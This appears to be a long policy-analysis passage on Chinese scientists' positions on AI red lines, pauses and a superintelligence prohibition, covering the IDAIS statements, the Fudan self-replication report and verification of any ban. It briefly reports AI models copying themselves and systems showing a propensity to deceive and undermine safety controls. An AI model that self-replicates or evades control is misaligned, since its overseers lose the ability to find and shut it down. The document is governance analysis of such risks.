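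The line also forbids models from being able to improve themselves without people, even if the director has permitted it. The useful test is what would happen if he withdrew his permission. If a person has to release the computing power for every training run, and the models can't get round that person, the research would stop. If the models could carry on regardless, the laboratory has crossed the line, whatever policies the director has signed.

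A laboratory whose models do much of the research has therefore probably not crossed the line, as long as people still do some necessary part of the work. A laboratory crosses the line if its models could do all of the research, even with standing permission. The problem is that people's share of the research could fall from 60 per cent to 2 per cent without the laboratory crossing the line, although by then nobody there might understand how the latest model worked.

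The line is also too broad for weak systems, because it sets no minimum level of capability. In his programme slides, Zeng warned that a self-evolving AI might change its goals, or learn to cheat people without their noticing. The slides also describe his laboratory's work on simulated neural networks that evolve better structures. That work is harmless, and people set it up, but a regulator applying the line literally would have to check that they had assisted enough. A capability threshold like the one the signatories proposed for registering models would have exempted this work.

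### The Fudan claim

Less than a year after the Beijing meeting, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI models had copied themselves. They called successful self-replication an essential step towards AI outsmarting people, according to Cuthbertson's (2025) article in the Independent, *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself*.

Critics did not dispute that the models had copied themselves. They thought the task was ordinary programming and not especially hard, so it was no sign that the models could improve themselves. They pointed out that people could easily shut down such a copy. Existing computer viruses also copy themselves, and people contain them because they are fragile and don't become more capable as they spread.

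Both sides have a point. The line covers copying and improvement separately, so if the models could copy themselves without help, they had crossed it as the Beijing signatories wrote it, even though the task was easy. But the signatories presumably chose copying because they feared a system that people could no longer find and switch off, and the Fudan result doesn't show that any model could survive outside a laboratory or would try to. The result is better evidence that the line was set at too low a level of danger than that a catastrophe was near.

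### Venice, Shanghai and London

| Statement | The Safe AI Forum's partners | Main danger | Role of the red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute, an American think tank | Loss of control and malicious use | Developers should show that they will not cross the Beijing lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and escape from human control | The world should agree on lines that inspectors can verify |
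| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Attacks by people who use AI | None by name |

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories tried to repair some weaknesses of the Beijing text by adding "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design was safe. States could also forbid further training until independent experts had approved the case.

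This is the closest any of the scientists' statements comes to a rule about when to stop, although the signatories wrote only that states "could" require it. Two of the signatories, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote the paper on the AI-45° Law with Zhou Bowen later that year. The paper's "yellow line" works much like an early-warning threshold.

The Venice group also asked states to keep safety cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities. It wanted new funds to develop ways to check developers' claims, and eventually other governments' claims, through audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such checks, neither China nor the United States would have much reason to believe that the other was keeping to a red line. The signatories now included someone from a leading American laboratory, Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

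By the Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025, deception had moved from last on the list of red lines to the centre of the discussion. Yao had warned the month before that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, and gave examples.

According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), the signatories wanted developers to be required to test their models rigorously and to monitor them before and after release. They also wanted an international body to coordinate red lines that others could verify, and researchers to develop systems that are safe by design. The last request is close to Zhou Bowen's slogan about "making safe AI". Zhou attended and his laboratory was a host, but IDAIS lists neither him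 nor Zeng Yi as a signatory. It does list Pan Xudong, who worked on the Fudan study.

The Shanghai claim does not necessarily mean that a system had crossed the Beijing line on deception, which covers only systems that can consistently mislead people. But within 16 months of drawing the five lines, scientists had reported behaviour close to two of them, replication and deception. They could respond only with another statement, because no regulator was responsible for acting on the first.

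The fifth meeting was at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Its statement, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely, and saw biological attacks as a slower danger of the same kind.

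Their remedies are also more concrete than anything from Beijing. The signatories want a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, under which governments and developers set levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release. They say trusted defenders should get early access to models so they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and companies that make synthetic DNA should have to screen their orders. They were particularly worried about models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Several Chinese laboratories release their best models this way, so acting on this concern would be harder for them than for most.

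The Beijing red line on cyberattacks forbids a system to attack *autonomously*, so it would not have stopped a criminal, who might direct a model one step at a time. The London group was concerned with such criminals, and its statement filled that gap. But the statement mentions loss of control, the reason for most of the Beijing list, only at the end, as one of the future risks that the trouble in cyberspace should warn us about.

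The London statement, the most recent of the five, says little about loss of control, the problem that set the series apart from ordinary talks on AI security. The scientists had probably not stopped worrying about it, since Yao and Bengio signed in both London and Shanghai. They probably focused on other threats because hacking looked like a very close danger, and because the American and Chinese governments could oppose terrorist attacks together without either having to accept that its own laboratories might build something uncontrollable.

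### What a signature commits a scientist to

The Beijing statement has no legal force, although the AGORA database lists it as "enacted". Its text is addressed almost entirely to governments and developers. People signed as individuals, so Zhang Peng's signature did not bind Zhipu. A signatory whose laboratory crossed a red line would have faced only embarrassment.

The lines also prohibit actions by AI systems, which cannot be held to a promise. A laboratory's director would have found it much harder to sign a line that began "No laboratory should build". Zeng, Guan and colleagues, writing separately about red lines against existential risk, wanted to constrain the people and organisations involved in advanced AI as well as the systems.

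Some signatories had the power to act on one request, that a third of research budgets go to safety. Huang Tiejun chaired BAAI, and Zhang Peng and Tian Tian ran companies, so they could at least have pushed for it in their own organisations. The organisers' accounts of the later meetings don't mention any laboratory that had reached a third.

No government appears to have adopted the five lines. The nearest official commitment came in November 2024, when, as MIRI notes, Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, a subject the list doesn't cover. The agreement restricts how governments use AI, and both countries could accept it without slowing any laboratory down.

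Companies have made promises that overlap with the red lines. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such frameworks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted developers to have to convince regulators.

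Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. According to the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), a new version published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 added the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI. The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai had ended the day before. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, led the work, and two of its staff had just signed the Shanghai statement. This is probably the most direct link between the dialogues and Chinese industry, although nothing suggests that the companies adopted the five red lines.

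### The 2025 call at the United Nations

In September 2025, during the annual session of the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The petition asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and no UN body has adopted the call.

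Many of the Chinese signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had also taken part in IDAIS, including Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Zeng wrote that the lines would need "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase from Wang Yangming, the Confucian thinker he also draws on for machine morality. The Global Call's *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), among the initial signatories. Z.ai and BAAI signed as organisations, which went further than anything their leaders did in Beijing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

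The signatories did not endorse the five lines or any others, which makes the call easier to sign than the Beijing statement and far easier than the open letter asking for a prohibition on superintelligence. The campaigners do offer examples of red lines, which range much more widely than the Beijing list and include lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and children's safety. One example is a ban on any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it, which repeats part of what the scientists had asked for at Ditchley.

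Another example is the Beijing line on replication and improvement, which the campaigners credit to a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. In their version, systems must not be capable of replicating or "significantly" improving themselves without "explicit human authorization". This omits the requirement for human assistance, which was the main ground for objecting to the laboratory that runs on standing permission. Its director could now defend himself fairly well by pointing to his signed policy. The campaigners may have meant only to shorten the sentence, but diplomats who worked from their wording would start with a weaker line than the one the scientists signed.

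Experts trying to work out the details have found it easier to agree on which subjects need red lines than on where to draw them. Seventy-six of them, from 16 countries, met in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) presents the resulting proposals, which cover seven areas, including loss of control. The organisers warn that these ideas have notable support but not full consensus.

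By mid-2026 the campaigners could point to six workshops, contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and supportive remarks by political leaders, including China's premier, Li Qiang, but not to a draft agreement. Consultations before one intergovernmental AI meeting that summer drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most other groups put safety first, but only governments can sign the agreement the campaigners want.

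## The case for pausing or prohibiting superintelligence

A red line leaves developers free to build any system that does not cross it. Several of the scientists who signed the red-line statements have also asked developers to stop building the most advanced systems. Their demands set different conditions for resuming development.

| Form | What ends it | Chinese supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A date | Zeng Yi (2023) |
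| Conditional prohibition | Proof that certain conditions hold, however long that takes | Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and apparently Xue Lan (2025) |
| Permanent ban | Nothing | None of the ten main figures |

Zhou Zhihua comes closest to supporting a permanent ban. He thinks researchers should not pursue strong AI at all, but he was advising colleagues, not proposing a law. Gao Wen opposes stopping that research.

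### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not explain what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

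Zeng Yi signed and gave his reasons to Wenhui Bao that May. He said generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said companies were all building large models, but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought they had started experimenting too early and too aggressively. He considered AI as important a threat as climate change, and possibly a more urgent one.

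Zeng did not think a six-month pause was long enough to understand the risks and guard against them, but he called it worth trying and much better than no preparation. That is a reasonable defence of a pause, but it also shows the main weakness of one, which is that it ends on a set date whether or not anyone is ready.

He signed because he worried about false information, which makes people trust one another less, and about organisations handing decisions to AI tools that cannot bear responsibility for them. These concerns have little to do with superintelligence and would apply even if it were impossible. He described the models of 2023 as information processing that only looks intelligent.

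Huang Tiejun's support is much less certain. Wenhui Bao and MIRI both name only Zeng as a Chinese signatory, and MIRI had good reason to collect such names. Signing would also have been in tension with Huang's 2018 view that nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence.

The pause proposed in the letter would also have restricted Chinese laboratories less than American ones. No Chinese company had shown a model as capable as GPT-4, so Chinese laboratories could have kept training up to that level while OpenAI waited. A company with a 12-month lead might have lost half of it. Zeng may have signed sincerely, but his signature doesn't show how Chinese scientists would respond to a pause that mainly held back their own laboratories.

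Liang Zheng, deputy head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, was calmer in an interview with the same newspaper. He accepted that regulators face the "Collingridge dilemma", in which they cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and once it does, acting is often too late or too expensive. But he thought people had repeatedly found ways to deal with it. Carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. This is a good argument about harms that people can learn from, but a loss of control over superintelligence might leave them unable to do so.

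Even Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, called stopping AI development naive that month. He changed his mind and signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

Zeng and Zhang Yaqin also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, which was easy for them because it did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

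### What Chinese respondents thought of a pause

Zeng's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence surveyed people in China about the letter within days, using an anonymous online questionnaire. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 566 people had replied by 4 April 2023.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
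| Supported a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% |
| Opposed a pause | 30.57% |
| Did not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

These figures leave out about 7 per cent of the respondents. Most of the respondents had used large models, so they were probably better informed about AI than the Chinese public and more likely to benefit from it.

Nearly 83 per cent of those who opposed a pause still supported a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance, compared with 91 per cent of all respondents. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71 per cent opposed the pause and 81.43 per cent supported the framework. Both percentages fit a group of 70 people, so a few different answers would have changed them noticeably.

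A compulsory framework is not a substitute for a pause, though. The centre asked about models "used in social services", so a developer could train a dangerous model and keep it inside the company without breaking such a rule.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite Chinese students found less support for a pause than a poll it cites by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 51 per cent of American adults supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. The samples and wording differed, so the comparison is only rough.

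### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute's list of open letters later showed more than 134,000 signatures.

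The evidence for the Chinese signatories varies. The institute's newsletter names Andrew Yao, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names both Yao and Zhang Yaqin. In April 2026, Zeng Yi said the statement was raised by "Professor Lan Xue, and me", along with the institute's founder, Max Tegmark. Xue, who was on the same panel, neither contradicted him nor called for a prohibition. The newsletter also lists a "Peng Zhang" among AI company executives. This may be Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed the Beijing red lines, but the name is common and the newsletter doesn't give his company.

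Their signatures mean more than Zeng's did in 2023 because Chinese laboratories had become serious competitors by October 2025, so a worldwide prohibition would have constrained them too. Yao, Zhang and Xue are also senior and well connected to the government. But like the scientists who drew the red lines, they signed as individuals, and nothing suggests that the government shares their position.

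The prohibition is narrower than the 2023 pause because it covers only superintelligence. One supporter, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, thinks it forbids only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and that a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development. The narrow scope makes the statement easier to sign, but someone has to recognise the dangerous step before a laboratory takes it. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the signatories believe companies aim to reach superintelligence within the coming decade.

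The signatories also did not define "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in. If 70 per cent of AI researchers thought a project was safe and 30 per cent thought it would probably kill everyone, a company might well call that a broad consensus, even though most people would not board an aeroplane if 30 per cent of its engineers expected it to crash.

### Would the Chinese public agree?

The closest thing to evidence on public buy-in in China is the strong AI survey by Zeng and Sun, published ten days before the date on the pause letter. They asked 13 questions between 18 May and 14 July 2021, including whether strong AI could be achieved and when, whether people should develop it, whether it threatened human existence, and whether it could live in harmony with people.

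The respondents included 63 experts with honours from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or one of three professional associations. Huang Tiejun helped reach these organisations.

| Respondents who agreed that | All | Honoured experts |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses a risk to human existence | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with people | About 69% | 69.35% |
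| People are willing to live in harmony with it | About 69% | 75.81% |

If everyone answered both of the top two questions, at least 45 per cent of respondents believed both that strong AI was a risk to human existence and that people should develop it. The experts were slightly more worried than the rest and slightly more in favour of developing it, though the difference is only two or three people.

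Zeng and Sun say that their survey mainly reached young and middle-aged students and scholars connected with AI. Only about 55 respondents were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and they were the least enthusiastic group, with 63.64 per cent in favour of development. The results do not represent the Chinese public and are best read as the opinions of people in and around Chinese AI who were interested enough to respond.

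In 2023 Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority's views. By 2025 Zeng was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which he and Sun had included in strong AI. The two positions are compatible, because respondents could want strong AI to be developed eventually but prohibited until it was safe, an answer the questionnaire did not offer. If the 77 per cent were typical, public opinion in China would be a weak barrier to superintelligence, and nearly all the protection would have to come from the scientists.

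### "Better slow than sorry"

Zeng explained his reasons most fully in a People's Daily interview that China Daily published in English in February 2026. He described AGI as a tool with broad uses and superintelligence as "a life-like entity" that would develop autonomous consciousness and think in ways people could not follow, which would make it harder to control.

His argument doesn't need a premise this strong, because a system can escape control without being conscious. The premise also leaves AGI permitted, although the 2023 symbiosis principles he helped draft described AGI, too, as having life. The change matters because a company that may legally build AGI could use it to do the research for superintelligence.

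Zeng's next premise is that it is uncertain whether a superintelligence would be kind or malevolent. Uncertainty is a strong reason to stop when people cannot reverse the worst outcome, and Zeng ends the interview by warning of an "irreversible and perilous situation". Uncertainty alone does not justify stopping, since people have never known all the effects of a new technology.

Under that premise, a small reduction in risk can justify a delay. If superintelligence would benefit people equally in each of the next 1,000 years, a five-year delay would lose half a per cent of the total benefit. If building it immediately carried a 10 per cent chance of ending everything, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance to about 9.5 per cent. But this calculation adds everyone's welfare together, and people who die during the delay from diseases that a superintelligence could have cured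 would not benefit later. The delay must also reduce the risk, so somebody has to use the time for safety research.

Zeng also expects current methods, which rely on repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation, to deal with privacy leaks and disinformation but not to align a superintelligence. This is the premise that most directly supports a stop, because if these methods worked for superintelligence too, companies could fix faults as they went. Zeng's claim is a prediction about a system that doesn't exist, and Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, are more hopeful about improving oversight.

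His last premise is that safety requires global cooperation, even if one country could build the first superintelligence alone. He says countries with advanced AI, a group that would include China, have a greater duty to prevent "reckless development" while there are no rules.

He recommends only that people "slow down a bit", which is much milder than the call for prohibition he had signed, and he gives no criteria for resuming. His premises imply that developers would need an alignment method that does not depend on human feedback, a thorough search for hazards, and international rules. It is unclear whether he would also require his "ideal vision", a machine that develops morality by itself.

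China Daily's editors introduced the prohibition as "temporary", but it would end only if its conditions were met, and on Zeng's premises they might never be. The signatories, who include Zeng, ask for superintelligence to be safe and controllable. Zeng, however, hopes that it will be safe because it cares about people, even though they could not fully control it. The altruistic superintelligence he wants could therefore fail to meet the conditions in the statement he signed.

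### The panel with Bernie Sanders

Sanders held his panel in Washington on 29 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and Zeng and Xue joined by video from China. Zeng said there that nobody has the evidence or the method to keep superintelligence safe, which is the closest he has come to stating a condition for lifting the prohibition.

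Zeng said, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He objected to the way companies design it. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, which he took to mean that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data. He politely disagreed with another panellist, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who thought extinction was the most likely outcome. Zeng believes a scientific breakthrough could produce a "super altruistic" AI, so he thinks a permanent ban would mean losing something valuable.

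He also told the panel that a provably 100 per cent safe AI may be scientifically impossible. He cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that there are mathematical questions no general method can solve. Turing's best-known example is that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

However, that result is about all programs at once, and particular programs can still be checked. A program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop, and engineers have proved much longer programs correct. Developers could, in principle, build only systems they knew how to check. A bigger obstacle is that a proof of safety would need a mathematical definition of "safe", and nobody has one.

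Zeng's practical conclusion, that developers should "maximize the level of safety" before they go further, doesn't depend on Gödel. But the highest level of safety they can achieve could still be too low, and he did not say how much risk he would accept. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction amounts to about 8 million deaths on average.

### How would anyone know that a rival had stopped?

Some respondents to the 2023 questionnaire wrote that truly stopping was impossible. One reason to agree is that governments would have to check on one another, and neither the 2023 letter nor Zeng's interview explains how they would do so.

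If China and the United States agreed to a prohibition, each could look for large data centres, measure their electricity use and count the chips that companies bought, but this would reveal little about what the chips were doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions can look much like one that trains a new model. The ordinary industry is also enormous. Sanders said that four companies expected to spend almost $700 billion on data centres in 2026. A secret project that needed 2 per cent of a country's AI chips might fall within the count's margin of error.

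A prohibition on superintelligence would be harder to check than the pause proposed in 2023. For the pause, inspectors could have set a limit based on the computing power used to train GPT-4. Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need, so any limit would be a guess, and it would become outdated as methods improved. If better methods halved the number of chips required each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a prohibition would need only about 3,000 five years later. A conditional prohibition gives safety researchers more time than a pause, but it becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

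Inspectors would also have to look inside laboratories that were legally building AGI. Krueger told the panel that leading companies were already trying to automate AI research. An inspector would need to know whether a model was designing a better chatbot or its own successor, and might have to read the laboratory's experiment records to find out. Companies would resist this, and governments would suspect the inspectors of spying. The software records and chip mechanisms that the scientists proposed in Venice are meant to address this problem, but they still need to be developed.

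Tegmark thinks shared incentives can make up for a lack of trust. Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other, he told the panel, but each knew that nuclear war would be suicide for the other side too. In the same way, neither government would want to build superintelligence once its officials understood that whoever built it first would lose control of it.

Officials in both countries are unlikely to be certain of this, and some will think that their own engineers could control superintelligence, so verification would matter. Reagan and Gorbachev did not rely on incentives alone. The missile treaty they signed in 1987 allowed each side to inspect the other's bases.

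Suppose a government values a secret superintelligence at 10 and being caught at −30. It no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of being caught reaches 25 per cent, so inspectors could miss most secret projects and still deter them. But if the government believed that superintelligence would give it permanent dominance, and valued that at 270, inspectors would need a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Zeng's scientific argument that nobody can control a superintelligence therefore also helps with verification, because officials who accept it will see less to gain from cheating.

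Xue Lan's proposals are more modest. He wants "safe zones" where Chinese and American researchers can work together on safety. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account by the Tsinghua institute he heads, lists shared risk monitoring and mutual recognition of standards among his ideas. In the institute's version of his answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he also suggests joint emergency protocols. These measures would not uncover a secret project, but two governments that already shared data on accidents would find it easier to agree on inspections.

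The reaction in Washington suggests that cooperation is far off. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of it a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A government that thinks this way places a very high value on building superintelligence first, so only nearly perfect inspections would persuade it to stop.

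## The view that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity

Other Chinese scientists, along with officials and company heads, think slowing AI development would endanger China more than AI itself would. The phrase 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity", sums up this view. *Anquan* (安全) means both "security" and "safety", so the ending could equally be translated as "the greatest lack of safety".

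### The phrase and the Party's formula

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, is the senior figure most closely linked to the phrase. He is also a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, according to *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026). On 28 October 2026 the financial news outlet Caixin (2026) published an interview with him headlined, in translation, "AI development must go together with *anquan*; not developing is the greatest insecurity". Two weeks earlier, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for an international body to coordinate safeguards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks.

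Gong told Caixin that people should not halt AI development until absolute safety is achieved. He wanted flexible regulation, ethical rules built into engineering, and monitoring of models throughout their life cycle. The headline's wording may be the editors' rather than his, and its first half is much milder than its second.

Others have made the same claim in different words. In March 2025 Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the internet security company 360, told a state news agency that the biggest risk in AI was falling behind, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). He was speaking just before the annual meeting of China's top political advisory body, of which he is a member. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that he wanted regulators to tolerate some of the false statements that chatbots make. His argument was about rules for products and hardly touched on superintelligence.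 Gao Wen came close to the phrase when he said in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", but the reports of his remarks don't show him using it.

The Communist Party's own formula is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security". People's Daily (2026) applied it to AI in June, quoting Xi Jinping's call, at the 2018 Politburo session that Gao led, to assess and prevent AI's potential risks and protect national security. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes development and security as both reinforcing and competing with each other in Chinese policy debates.

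Under the formula, an official has to weigh development against security. The phrase in Caixin's headline makes that much easier, because failing to develop now counts as a security problem too. An official who wants three more months of safety tests before a model's release can no longer justify the delay simply by citing security.

### Three premises

Nobody in this debate seems to have set the argument out in full, but it needs roughly these premises:

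1. A country that falls behind in AI is exposed to the countries ahead of it.
2. Defending against AI requires AI that is about as capable.
3. People can manage the present risks without slowing down.

The first has the most evidence behind it. American restrictions have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology (Fortune, 2026), and Gao's laboratory is on the US Entity List. In mid-September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained that "certain countries" use such lists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

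But this premise is about relative position, so it counts against a slowdown only if China slows more than its rivals or gets stuck behind them. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead. If both countries freeze their models, China stays nine months behind until the freeze ends. If both accept a ceiling at the current American level, Chinese laboratories can catch up in nine months. A Chinese official could reasonably reject the freeze and accept the ceiling.

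"Not developing" is also a poor description of a slowdown at the frontier. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2025 message to the Politburo explains that the government has emphasised spreading AI through the economy rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Hospitals could keep introducing existing models while laboratories waited to train more capable ones. China would lose something by slowing the frontier, since better models are more useful, but much less than "not developing" implies.

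The second premise is strong for cyberattacks. A bank can fix weaknesses before criminals find them only if its tools are about as good as the criminals' tools. Chinese developers similarly argue that publishing their models' weights lets security teams inspect the models, adapt them and use them for defence, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The scientists who met in London in April 2026 also wanted defenders to have early access. But their proposal depends on delaying general release, so the need for defence doesn't by itself show that developers should go faster.

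The other scientists in the debate would reject the third premise. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Gong defended a similar view at the Hong Kong forum where Gao spoke. He said AI was an engineering system that people had built, not an uncontrollable natural force, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

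People can build things they do not control, as Zhang Bo said of neural networks in 2022. Gong's comparison with aviation is better, but it supports him less than he seems to think. Manufacturers must show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and regulators ground aircraft when they doubt their safety. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China's regulator was the first to ground the model. Gong could reply that the regulator acted on evidence from crashes, and he does want reporting of AI incidents to be compulsory. Learning from accidents works as long as people can recover from the first serious one.

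Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, made a more unusual version of this argument in September 2026. According to *放緩AI恐慌？*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, he said that Chinese AI companies could not yet perceive the risks at the frontier, and that American companies noticed them only because their models were more advanced. He concluded that Chinese developers should accelerate until they could really feel the risks too, which would require the kind of chips Huawei sells.

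Xu did not deny that the risks were real. If he is right about why American developers noticed them first, Chinese laboratories could learn from the Americans' incident reports without having incidents of their own. His advice makes sense only if those reports cannot be trusted or the risks are mild enough for Chinese laboratories to experience firsthand.

### Where *anquan* changes its meaning

The three premises use *anquan* in different senses, which the single word in the conclusion hides.

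| Premise | What *anquan* protects | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind leaves a country exposed | The state and its economy | Rival states |
| Defence needs capable AI | Networks and infrastructure | Attackers who use AI |
| Present risks are manageable | People affected by an AI system | The system itself |

In the first sense, the phrase is a plausible claim about international politics, but in the last sense it is false, because an AI system that nobody has built cannot escape anyone's control. The phrase is persuasive partly because listeners can accept it in the first sense and then apply it to worries about losing control of AI.

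Official usage makes it easy to move between technical safety and national security. The State Council's 2025 white paper on national security has a section on putting political security first. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that senior party leaders had for years called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in contexts that suggested national security and sovereign control more than technical safety. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi combined the two in a single point, calling for AI to remain under human control and for all sides to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). The first request is a technical matter, and the second was aimed at export controls.

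Calling not developing AI the "greatest" insecurity relies on some estimate of how likely and how harmful falling behind is compared with losing control of AI, and the phrase doesn't supply one. As an invented example, suppose that falling behind has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would do China 20 units of harm, while losing control of a superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance and would do 2,000 units. The expected harms are 10 and 20 units, so loss of control is the greater danger although it is far less likely. If its chance were 0.1 per cent, it would be the smaller danger.

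### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun defended going faster in mid-2025, when an interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to push both capability and safety. According to Logogram, he answered that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that the right response is to build a stronger shield. The image fits the question because the Chinese word for "contradiction" (矛盾) is literally "spear-shield", from an ancient story about a man who claimed to sell both a spear that could pierce anything and a shield that nothing could pierce.

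That answer is hard to reconcile with the 2023 pause letter, if Huang signed it as Logogram says. In the same interview, he credited the letter with keeping GPT-5 from being released. That is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But it suggests that he still thought well of the letter, and he gave no sign of having changed his mind.

The two positions can be reconciled to some extent. A pause does not require anyone to give up existing models. It stops people building more capable ones for a while, which gives work on defences time to catch up. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and a more capable model appears every six months. The defences are always two models behind. Doubling the speed of both kinds of work leaves them two behind, while a six-month pause in development cuts the gap to one for a time. Huang's answer works without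 a pause only if work on defences speeds up more than development does. He has doubted that people would invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development.

His image also assumes that someone controls the spear. It fits hacking, where defenders can strengthen their networks against an attacker, but not a superintelligence that escapes control, which could be better than people at finding the gaps in any shield they had designed. Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, under which safety must keep pace with capability, falls between Huang's two positions because it would hold back capability whenever safety fell too far behind.

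### The response to the American calls of September 2026

Huang was answering an interviewer's general question, but a year later Chinese officials had to respond to an actual proposal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on leading laboratories to slow down so that safety research could catch up. His plan involved outside evaluators, regulatory standards in democratic countries and possibly global coordination. He also wanted the United States to keep a strong lead over China by strictly controlling chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

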